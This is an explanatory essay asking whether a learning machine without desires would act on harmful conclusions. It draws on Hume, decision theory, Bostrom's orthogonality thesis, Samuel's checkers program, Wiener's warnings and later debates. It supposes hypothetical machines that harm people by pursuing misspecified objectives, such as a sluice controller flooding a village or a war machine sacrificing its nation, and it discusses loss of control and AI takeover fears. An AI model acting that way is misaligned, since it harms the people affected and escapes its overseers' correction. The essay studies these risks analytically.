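# Would a learning machine without desires or feelings act on harmful conclusions?

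## Belief, desire and action

A learning machine is a computer system that adjusts itself on the basis of data or experience. It may learn something dangerous, such as that two common chemicals make a poison or that a dam would fail under a certain load. Some hold that learning only yields knowledge, and that a machine without drives (standing tendencies to seek or avoid something, such as hunger or fear in animals) would do nothing with a harmful conclusion. Others reply that optimisation, which means searching among options or adjusting a system to raise a score, makes a machine pursue what it has learned whether or not it feels anything. Both positions bear on a much older philosophical question about whether a belief can move anyone to act without a desire.

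"Acting on a conclusion" can mean three things. Suppose a computer controls a sluice above a valley and has learned that opening the sluice would fill a reservoir and probably flood a village. The computer might report this by printing the forecast for an engineer. It might use the conclusion to choose whether to open the sluice, then run a motor to carry out the choice. Or it might pursue the goal of a full reservoir over many steps, opening the sluice, reading the gauge, and opening more gates until the water reaches the mark. Computer scientists call a system an "agent" if it chooses actions in a series of steps and observes their results. The term does not imply consciousness. The claim that knowledge is harmless is most plausible for a machine that only reports, although a forecast can change the outcome if people act on it.

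### Hume's argument and its modern form

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. On his account, we reason either about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or about causes and effects. Mathematics alone moves no one to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Knowledge of causes doesn't move us by itself either. When we expect pain or pleasure from an object, we feel averse or drawn to it, and reasoning extends that feeling to the object's causes and effects. Someone indifferent to both a cause and its effect has no reason to care that one produces the other.

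Hume then concluded that reason cannot restrain an impulse either, because only a contrary impulse can do that and reason cannot supply one. He therefore wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By "passions" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions. On this view, the sluice computer's knowledge that a flood will follow gives it no impulse to open the sluice or to keep it shut. If something else in the system favours opening, the forecast of a flood will not stop it.

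Hume added that passions represent nothing and so cannot be true or false. We can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake about what exists or about which means will work. A man may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and the longing stops when someone convinces him that it does not. Without such a mistake, Hume held, even a person who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not reasoning badly.

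Philosophers now defend a tidier version of this view, called the Humean theory of motivation. Its standard statement is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). Richard Holton (2009) explains the theory in his lecture notes, *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, with the example of a man standing on somebody's foot. The man has a normative reason to get off, which is a fact that counts in favour of doing so. His motivating reason for staying, the one that actually moves him, is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that standing there hurts. Smith's claim concerns only motivating reasons. He holds that each one consists of a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it.

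Beliefs and desires differ in their "direction of fit". Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Smith later restated the difference in terms of what each state does. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when its holder perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire for it tends to last and to dispose its holder to bring it about. A water controller shows a simple version of this difference. It stores a figure for the present level, which it overwrites whenever the gauge reads differently, and a figure for the target level, which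 it keeps while it works the gates until the gauge reading matches.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that the definition works for people. Some beliefs, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, persist despite every contrary appearance. Some desires do not persist, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. Smith cannot fix the definition by requiring that the person accept the contrary perception, because accepting it is already believing it, and the definition would then rely on the notion of belief it was meant to explain. These are good objections to a general analysis of belief and desire. They matter less for the water controller, where an engineer can look up which number the gauge overwrites, and more for a large trained network in which nobody has labelled the numbers.

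### Beliefs that motivate by themselves

Some philosophers reject the Humean picture. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel (1970) defended altruism as a requirement that reason places on desire and action, much as logic places requirements on thought. His argument required that beliefs could move people to act without help from a prior desire. To show this, he distinguished between unmotivated desires, which deliberation starts from, and motivated desires, which it produces. Consider someone who shops today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. Nagel agreed that we must say he wants to avoid hunger tomorrow, but thought this followed trivially from the fact that the thought of tomorrow moved the shopper to act. In Nagel's view, the desire is a logical condition of the shopper's acting but need not be a cause of it, so the belief alone may have moved him.

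Charles Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks this is a bad argument with undeserved influence. The description of what the man did may imply that he wants to avoid hunger, but it does not follow that the want played no part in causing his action. Similarly, a man's sunburn implies that he was in the sun, but the sun still caused the burn. Pigden concludes that Nagel has at most defeated one poor argument for the Humean theory, and only if our ordinary idea of wanting is not the idea of a cause.

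In *Reasons and Motivation*, Derek Parfit (1997) wrote that if someone jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief, the belief supplies their motivating reason, but they have no normative reason to jump. He also held that all normative reasons are "external", meaning that they do not depend on what the person already wants. Neither is quite the claim that a belief can move someone who has no desires at all, but together they give desires a smaller role in explaining reasons for action, and facts and beliefs about facts a larger one.

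Anti-Humeans favour moral beliefs as their example, but they differ over how these beliefs motivate. Some hold that the belief that I ought to keep a promise moves me directly, and others that it produces a desire to keep the promise, which moves me together with the belief. Humeans point out that two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief while only one of them gives. Their opponents answer that the other person must differ in some further belief or have a stronger competing motive. *Moral Motivation* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the Humean theory as probably still dominant and the dispute as unresolved, partly because it is unclear whether evidence or conceptual analysis ought to settle it.

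The anti-Humean view gives some reason for optimism about machines. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars with a taste for human brains. If moral beliefs motivate any rational being, then her awareness that eating Pigden's brains is wrong could be enough to stop her, even though she finds them delicious and cares nothing for his interests. By the same reasoning, a machine that learned that it is wrong to flood a village would have some motive to keep the sluice shut, without anyone having to install that motive.

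Anti-Humeans hold that a belief about what ought to happen can motivate action without a desire. I would not rely much on this to stop a machine from opening a sluice and flooding a village, and neither should an engineer. The machine would first have to believe that flooding the village is wrong, and it could learn any amount of hydrology without forming that belief. If it formed the belief and opened the sluice anyway, the anti-Humean would reply that it was not fully rational or had not really grasped the moral point. The theory therefore can't predict what a given machine will do unless we know whether it is rational in this demanding sense. If the theory is right, a machine that wrongly came to believe the village ought to be flooded would also have a motive to flood it, even if it had no desires.

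### Functional and felt desire

Much of the argument over machines depends on what counts as a desire. A person who wants tea tends to put the kettle on, but she also feels an urge, enjoys the thought of tea and finds her mind returning to it. Theories of desire differ over which of these is essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. This definition is too broad. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may become disposed to serve that way, even though he does not want to double-fault. Some philosophers therefore count a state as a desire only if its function is to bring about its own satisfaction, not if it merely happens to do so.

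Other theories define desire in terms of pleasure or learning. On a pleasure-based account, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming so. Galen Strawson defends such an account partly by imagining creatures that can feel pleased or displeased but cannot act, and that still seem to want things. Timothy Schroeder bases his account on the brain's reward system. He identifies a desire with the use of a representation to drive reward-based learning, a form of unconscious learning, so in principle a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel. Most people will find this hard to accept, according to the encyclopedia's entry.

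A functional desire is a state that makes a system tend to bring something about, whether or not the system feels anything. A felt desire is a conscious experience of wanting. Humeans need only functional desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, without mentioning any particular feeling. Smith likewise denies that desires must feel like anything. Hume allowed for "calm desires" that are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation", and thought people regularly mistook them for reason because they cause so little disturbance.

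Holton's notes include a man who compulsively switches on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from doing so. Many people hesitate to say that he wants the radios on, so perhaps a state without any feeling attached should not be called a desire. But he switches them on anyway, so this intuition is a reason to be careful with the word "want" and no reason to expect that a system without feelings will not act. To draw that conclusion, one would need to show that only felt desires produce action, and neither Hume nor Smith believed that.

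### The parts of a decision

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a vocabulary with no psychology in it. It lets us divide a decision into three parts:

- The world model is what a system has learned about how things are and what would follow from each action.
- The objective is the quantity that scores outcomes.
- The choice rule is the step that turns scores or predictions into one action, for instance by taking the option with the highest score.

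The usual way of combining them is expected utility. For each action *a*, one multiplies the score of every possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The world model supplies the probabilities P, and the objective supplies the scores U, which economists call utilities. A choice rule that maximises expected utility then picks the action with the largest total score, weighted by probability.

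In a numerical version of the sluice example, opening the sluice is certain to fill the reservoir and has a 0.9 probability of flooding the village. If the sluice stays shut, rain fills the reservoir with probability 0.2 and nothing floods. If a full reservoir scores 1 and a flood isn't scored, opening has an expected score of 1 and staying shut has 0.2, so the machine opens the sluice. If a flood scores −10, the expected score for opening falls to 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, while staying shut remains at 0.2, so the machine leaves the sluice shut.

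| Action | Chance that the reservoir fills | Chance of a flood | Value if a flood scores 0 | Value if a flood scores −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −8 |
| Leave shut | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both machines have learned the same probabilities, including that of a flood. One floods the village because its objective does not include the village, not out of malice. A small penalty for a flood would not have changed its choice, because opening remains the better option until the penalty exceeds about 0.89 of the value of a full reservoir (0.8 divided by 0.9).

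Without the scores, the machine has only a list of probabilities, which doesn't rank its options, so the choice rule has no scores to compare. This matches the first half of Hume's argument, that reason alone cannot motivate action. If the scores remain but the choice rule is replaced with an instruction to print the table, the machine reports its conclusion without acting on it. The world model alone therefore doesn't produce action, but whether that is reassuring depends on what engineers have connected to it.

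Adding "floods are bad" to the sluice machine's world model, as one more belief, changes nothing unless the choice rule takes that belief into account. Once the rule does so, the belief is serving as part of the objective. The philosopher David Lewis examined a similar proposal about people, that a rational person is motivated to bring something about to the extent that she believes it good. He argued that this leads to inconsistencies within standard decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires in different ways. Others have reformulated the proposal in response, and some researchers now treat desires as a kind of prediction.

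John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a large enough set of consistent choices between pairs of options determines how strongly the chooser prefers each thing to the others. An observer who watched the machine open the sluice could infer that it weighs a flood at less than 0.89, but could not tell from this behavior whether any such number exists inside the machine. Many devices contain no such number. A float valve lets water in when the level drops, without modeling or scoring the consequences, because its designer weighed them beforehand. Learning systems can be similar. Their objective may operate only during training, where it adjusts a policy, which maps situations to actions. Whether the finished system contains an objective of its own is a separate question.

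### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued against relying on a sufficiently intelligent machine to arrive at a decent objective by itself. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi forever.

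Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, which is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but the man could still plan flawlessly, and planning is what makes a system effective. Bostrom also admitted exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence.

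Hume's theory clearly supports the thesis, because if beliefs never motivate alone, learning more will not by itself replace one final goal with another. But Bostrom denied that the thesis needs Hume's theory, for three reasons. First, even if moral beliefs do motivate, a system might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. The sluice machine would be such a system if it gave a full reservoir much more weight than its belief that flooding is wrong. Second, an extremely intelligent system might never acquire those moral beliefs, since skill at predicting water levels does not entail moral insight. Third, it may be possible to build a powerful optimisation process so unlike a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire, and a theory about how the two interact would not apply to it.

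The appeal to an overriding desire is stronger than it may look. It would fail if, as J. L. Mackie took Plato to hold, anyone who truly knows the good will pursue it against every contrary inclination. But contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation. Even those who think that moral beliefs motivate by themselves allow that other motives can outweigh them. It is harder to assess whether a machine might never form the relevant beliefs, because nobody knows what a far more capable system would come to believe about ethics.

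The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goals are logically possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom noted that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not show that every intelligent system has a final goal, so it does not refute a proposal to build only a world model.

Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, objects in *Communications of the ACM* that Bostrom, in his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), treats having a goal as having a will. She argues that someone has to program a computer's goals in advance, and that what looks like will in a program only expresses a will that came before it. She may well be right about will, but she grants that programmed goals carry plenty of risk, and a programmed goal is enough for the sluice machine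 to flood the village.

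## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute with Wiener in 1960

In the 1950s a computer program learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, at checkers. Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and a version that learned in 1955, which he demonstrated on television in 1956, as Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies* recounts. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener cited such programs as machines that were already escaping full human control. Samuel replied that a machine has no will and that its programmer supplies any intentions it seems to have. He had described his program in enough detail for readers to check both men's claims against it.

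### How the program chose a move

Samuel explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, published in July 1959, that the program played by looking ahead. It listed every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on, usually at least three moves deep. It searched further where a capture was pending, up to a limit of twenty moves. It then scored each position where the search stopped, with higher scores better for the machine.

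The program chose its moves by a procedure called minimax. It worked backwards from the scores it found, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent would choose the lowest. It couldn't just head for the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to positions worth 20 and −7, while another allows replies that lead to 3 and 7. The first move is worth −7 and the second is worth 3, so the program plays the second.

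The score itself was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is the difference between the two sides on one feature, such as the number of pieces, mobility or control of the centre, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. Samuel said that a program able to search to the end of the game would only need to test whether it was still in the game. His program could not search that far, so it looked for an advantage in pieces. When it found no captures, it looked for a better position, which might lead to captures later. He described the features with small weights as "intermediate goals" on the way to what the features with larger weights measured.

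As a simplified example of how the weights work, suppose both sides have equal pieces and the program must choose between two moves. Move A leaves it slightly weak in mobility but strong in the centre, and move B does the reverse. The program starts with a weight of 2 on mobility and 1 on the centre, so it chooses move B. After learning changes the weights to 1 and 3, it chooses move A.

| Move | Mobility | Centre control | Score with weights 2 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 3 |
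|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The program plays B before learning and A afterwards, although the board and the rules are the same. As with the sluice machine, this change in play depends on the choice rule, here "play the highest". Without that rule, the same learning would only change the table the program prints.

Samuel's program had a mode in which it followed a "book game", a published game between strong players. At each turn it worked out and reported its own move, but then made the book's move instead. It also counted how many legal moves it rated above the book's and how many below. In this mode the program's own choice of move had no effect on the board, although it computed the same scores it would have used to play.

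Even in ordinary play, the program's only physical actions were to light lamps on a console and print a record. A move shown on the lamps counted because the program updated its own copy of the board and the human opponent accepted the move.

### How the program learned

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In the first, rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated by searching three moves ahead. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score, so it was in effect looking six moves ahead. It eventually held about 53,000 positions on tape. It played good openings and recognised most winning and losing endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved.

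Rote learning also ran into a problem that bears on whether knowledge alone produces action. Two kings against one is a win from almost any arrangement. Once the program had stored all of these arrangements as wins, every legal move led to a position marked as a win, including moves that wasted time, so it had no basis for choosing the move that would finish the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking a score slightly for each move of distance, so that a near win scored higher than a distant one and a distant loss higher than a near one. He called this a "sense of direction" and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed without it. More knowledge about which positions were won would not have helped, because the program already had it and needed a difference in score to choose between them.

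The second method adjusted the weights. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha did well enough, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad set of weights. Alpha used sixteen features at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied, and replaced those that seemed unimportant.

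At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score that look-ahead now gave for the current one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the features that had raised it needed more weight and those that had lowered it needed less. If the new score was lower, the reverse applied. Sutton (1988) called this the earliest and best-known use of temporal-difference learning, which corrects an earlier prediction by comparing it with a later one.

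Samuel limited how much a single comparison could change a weight. For each feature, the program kept a number between −1 and 1 that recorded how often the feature had pointed in the same direction as the correction. Each agreement moved this number towards 1 by 1/*N* of the remaining distance, and each disagreement moved it towards −1 in the same way. *N* started at 16, so a new feature went from 0 to 0.0625 after one agreement. The feature with the largest number received the maximum weight, and the others received that weight divided by a power of two. For example, a feature with a third of the largest number received an eighth of the maximum weight.

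In a first series of 28 games, at least twenty different features held the largest weight at different times. Two of them later regained the largest weight with the opposite sign, so the program counted against a move what it had earlier counted in its favour. Its play improved from extremely poor to what opponents called "better-than-average". After Samuel made the learning more stable, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. He concluded that a program could learn to play better than its author after eight or ten hours of machine play. After 28 games, however, the program still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

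### The term that learning could not change

The weight on piece advantage was the exception, because Samuel computed that term separately and did not let the program alter it. He wrote that the experimenter must fix its sign because it is "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he reversed the sign and left the rules, look-ahead and learning procedure unchanged, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them. This is a simple mechanical example of Hume's claim that reasoning about causes and effects does not determine which effects to bring about.

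Samuel explained in a footnote why learning needed this fixed term. Alpha adjusted its weights to make earlier scores agree with later ones, and it could do this trivially by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. It would then predict its later scores perfectly but play uselessly. Because piece advantage always stayed in the sum, a feature such as mobility gained weight if it tended to come before a gain in pieces. The program doubled its adjustments when the number of pieces had changed.

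The fixed term was therefore the objective for most of what the program learned, but Samuel also built in other standards. A separate test checked whether either side was unable to move, which is how a player actually loses at checkers. A neutral part of the program also judged who had won when Alpha played Beta. Piece advantage was itself a substitute for winning, and it worked well because the player with more pieces usually wins. Later programmers found they could do without such a substitute. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, which Sutton and Barto treat as a successor to Samuel's, learned from a reward that was zero except when a player won the game.

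Piece advantage also functioned as a desire, in the minimal sense that the program never revised its weight in the light of experience and kept choosing moves that led to more pieces. The learned weights are harder to classify. The program revised them whenever its forecasts went wrong, as one revises a belief, but it also chose moves that raised the scores they produced, as one acts on a desire. Neither kind of weight required the machine to feel anything.

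### Wiener's warning

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared in *Science* in May, adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago in December 1959. In it he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore remain under its maker's control. He pointed to checkers programs that could outplay their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and learning. The programmers had supplied the list of features, but the programs decided how much weight to give each one. He concluded that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

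Wiener gave two reasons why a learning machine could be dangerous. As the machine learns, its designer loses a working understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. The machine may also act so fast that people might not understand what it is doing until the damage is done. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a switch that would stop the machine but not know that it is time to use it.

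In two of Wiener's examples, the machine does harm by succeeding at its task. A factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war would have to train on war games, since it would learn from a real war too late. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. Wiener warned that before people use a fast machine whose actions they cannot undo, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

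Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. Unlike the bottle factory, which has only the purpose its owner gave it, a slave has purposes of his own that conflict with his master's.

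Wiener returned to Samuel's program in his book *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963. He explained that the program gives each legal move a "figure of merit" and plays the move with the largest, and that it learns by changing the weights used to calculate these figures. He granted that, in one sense, Samuel had built all of this intelligence into the machine. But he argued that Samuel would have had no trouble beating the program if he had foreseen all of its new habits, and that for a time it beat Samuel rather consistently.

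In the book, Wiener also made his point about purposes more exact by arguing that a machine can learn only if there is a definite measure of success. His counterexample was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where nobody can learn to win because the Queen keeps changing the rules. Once there is such a measure, it alone guides the machine's behavior, so a machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the definition of victory includes survival. Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 on a magic talisman and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He concluded that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it for that purpose".

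### Samuel's reply

According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, press coverage presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the nineteenth-century writer who imagined machines taking control of mankind. Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his argument. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "or they are subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

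Samuel kept this view for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

### Derived intentions

Samuel was right that his program's aims came from him. He chose the game, fixed the value of pieces, wrote the list of features and specified how the weights would change. The program could not invent new features, because he had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. His reply also weakens the comparison with slaves, because a Greek philosopher had purposes before anyone enslaved him, while the checkers program had none before Samuel wrote it.

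Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" is a problem for his argument, because by using it he concedes that a machine can acquire aims that nobody stated, as long as they follow from stated ones by stated rules. His own program did so whenever it learned to seek a feature because that feature tended to come before a gain in pieces. One feature on his list measured how the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board. It had nothing to do with ordinary checkers lore, and he had found such features more or less by accident. If the program gave one of them a large weight, it was pursuing something that its programmer had never asked for and that an expert player might not recognise. Samuel knew the rule that produced the weight, but he could not tell from it beforehand what the weight would be.

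Wiener's examples require only what Samuel called subsidiary intentions. Suppose the war machine calculates that it can gain points by letting the enemy destroy one of its own cities. Its intention to sacrifice the city would derive from the instruction to win by rules that the programmer wrote. Samuel's dilemma, that one must either believe in magic or deny that people have wills, works only against someone who thinks a machine must have a will to be dangerous, and Wiener's examples of the war machine and the bottle factory don't depend on that.

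Of the two examples, the war machine is the clearer case of a machine that could act on a harmful conclusion. Like the sluice machine whose objective left out the village, it might forecast the loss correctly and proceed anyway. The bottle factory may have no information about sales, in which case it ruins its owner without having concluded anything about him. It also need not learn anything, since a fixed program for maximum output would do the same.

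Wiener claimed too much for the checkers program. Its win over Samuel shows that Samuel could not predict its moves, though he knew it would play to win pieces. It took about thirty seconds over each move, and he could stop it or restore its earlier weights by hand. Wiener also admitted that Samuel beat it again after some instruction and practice. The program is good evidence that learning can make a machine's methods unpredictable to its maker. The loss of control that worried Wiener also requires speed, serious consequences and a badly chosen purpose, and he relied on imagined cases for those.

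Samuel (1981), commenting on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952, thought Wiener was still right that the dangers of the machine are not those of "an independent will" but those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". This view comes close to settling the matter. An owner who asks his factory for as many bottles as possible has built his own shortcomings into it, and it will bankrupt him even though it has no will. Samuel also wrote that Wiener's later fears had turned out to be largely unjustified, but he based that judgement on how people had used computers over the previous two decades, and it did not follow from computers' lack of will.

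## A brain-like learner without the brain's drives

Samuel's checkers program played to capture pieces because Samuel had fixed their value. Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers who later founded the brain-research company Numenta, thinks engineers could build an intelligent machine without such an objective. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposed copying the principles of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain, without the older structures beneath it. He expects the resulting machine to understand the world without wanting anything from it. This is the purest version of the claim that learning alone does not lead to action, because his machine would consist only of a world model.

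### The map and the old brain

The neocortex is a sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick and roughly the size of a large dinner napkin, and it makes up about three quarters of the brain. Its regions look much alike whether they handle sight, touch or language, and Hawkins infers that they all run the same learning procedure. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence* (2021), he defined intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. With such a model, a person can predict that the cap of an unfamiliar water bottle will turn, click and come off. If it doesn't, they are surprised and correct the model.

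Hawkins compares a model like this to a map, which has no destination of its own and can be used for good or ill. In people, he says, older parts of the brain set the destination. His example is a hungry person whose neocortex recalls two places that had food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex produces both plans without any emotional response to either. The older brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that suppress the second plan. In the sluice machine's terms, the neocortex supplies the probabilities and the older brain supplies the scores.

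Many neuroscientists object to this anatomy. Birds and reptiles have a structure related to the neocortex, so the neocortex is not really new, and in mammals it works in constant loops with deeper structures. Hawkins's argument can still hold despite this objection, because it depends only on a division between a part that learns how things are and a part that rates what the first part learns. These parts could be separable in a machine even if they are closely connected in the brain.

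Hawkins thinks a bare map would be of little use. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called it inert until someone embeds it in something that acts. In his view, a useful machine would also need a physical or virtual body and some built-in sense of what to avoid. His own car, for example, follows his steering and pedals until it detects an imminent collision, and then it brakes. He argues that designers have to add such things. He compared a machine developing its own motives to a computer adding a register (a small store inside its processor) to itself, which no software can do.

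The register is a poor comparison for a learning system. Software cannot change a processor's wiring, but learning changes stored numbers, and a preference can consist of stored numbers. Samuel's program came to favour features of the board that he had never told it to seek, without any change to the computer. Hawkins's argument is stronger if the stored numbers only record predictions. It then applies to a machine that nobody has yet set up to make choices, and he agrees that somebody will have to do that.

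### Hawkins and Harris

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris argued with Hawkins about this on his podcast, *Making Sense*. According to the blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris said that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would lose track of what was happening inside them, and that with so much complexity there had to be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins agreed that there were risks, but not that they threatened human existence. He thought that worried people were confusing intelligence with the way humans have treated animals and each other. He said an intelligent machine would be more like a smart computer, and bad only if people put something bad into it, and he compared this to cars, which people could make badly but don't.

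Hawkins later told Fridman that the disagreement came down to Harris's use of the word "intuition". Hawkins thought Harris was guessing about something unknown, while he was describing a mechanism that he was building and understood. Fridman replied that engineers could understand how Twitter's recommendation system worked and still have no idea what it would do to a society once millions of people used it. Hawkins accepted that people could apply AI badly and fail to foresee the consequences. He denied only that the machine would decide by itself to destroy anyone. He said that people who wanted to worry about human extinction should worry about things that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses.

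Harris's argument from speed and complexity explains why a system that already acts might do something nobody foresaw, but not how a map would start to act. Hawkins's reply is also incomplete, because he can infer little from the cortical part about the parts that other people will attach to it. The remark about cars also assumes that whoever adds something dangerous would recognize the danger. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory made his machine dangerous by giving it an instruction that seemed harmless but was incomplete.

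### An urge that evolution produced

If a machine would have only the motives that people give it, why does anyone expect it to seize power? In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people wrongly generalize from primates to all intelligence. Intelligence helped our ancestors dominate others and so reproduce, but in itself it is a tool, like horns or claws, and doesn't produce a wish to dominate. Machines did not evolve by natural selection, so they did not need a survival instinct.

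Zador and LeCun support this with examples from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight over mates. Orangutans are largely solitary, and males sometimes fight for access to females. Zador and LeCun conclude that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers a few species and all of them evolved, but it shows that intelligence can exist without the urge to dominate.

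The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is adapted. He wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that natural selection happened to combine the two in our species. In his view, a designed intelligence could just as well resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

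These arguments deal with one kind of danger, a machine that wants power for its own sake. The machine they describe still has goals. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and they say that it can serve whatever goals we set. The sluice machine floods the village without any urge to dominate anybody.

Pinker considers almost exactly that case, imagining an AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam, which floods a town because it doesn't care about the people in it. He calls such stories self-refuting because they assume that designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to transform matter would be too stupid to understand what people meant. He writes that choosing the action that best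 satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence.

The point about testing is reasonable, although testing finds only the faults that someone thinks to look for. The point about stupidity conflicts with Pinker's own argument. If goals are extraneous to intelligence, intelligence cannot make the machine care about the town if it was never given that concern. Intelligence can balance the goals the machine has, but those goals may not include the people in the valley. The machine might fully understand that its owner would hate a flood, but that could be just another fact in its world model, like the belief that floods are bad.

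### Selection for usefulness

The argument that machines did not evolve is also not quite complete, because developers keep the versions that work and discard the rest. One might expect this selection to give machines something like a survival instinct. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, addressed this possibility in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* in November 2025, which he revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026.

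Drexler's argument depends on the difference between what natural selection and machine learning select for. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and one that dies before breeding passes on nothing. Every mental capacity of an animal therefore exists because it helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, or came along with something that did. Machine learning adjusts the numbers inside a system to reduce its errors on tasks, and researchers choose designs and data that improve the results. None of these steps rewards a system for continuing to exist. Even a failed intermediate version contributes, because the next adjustment starts from it.

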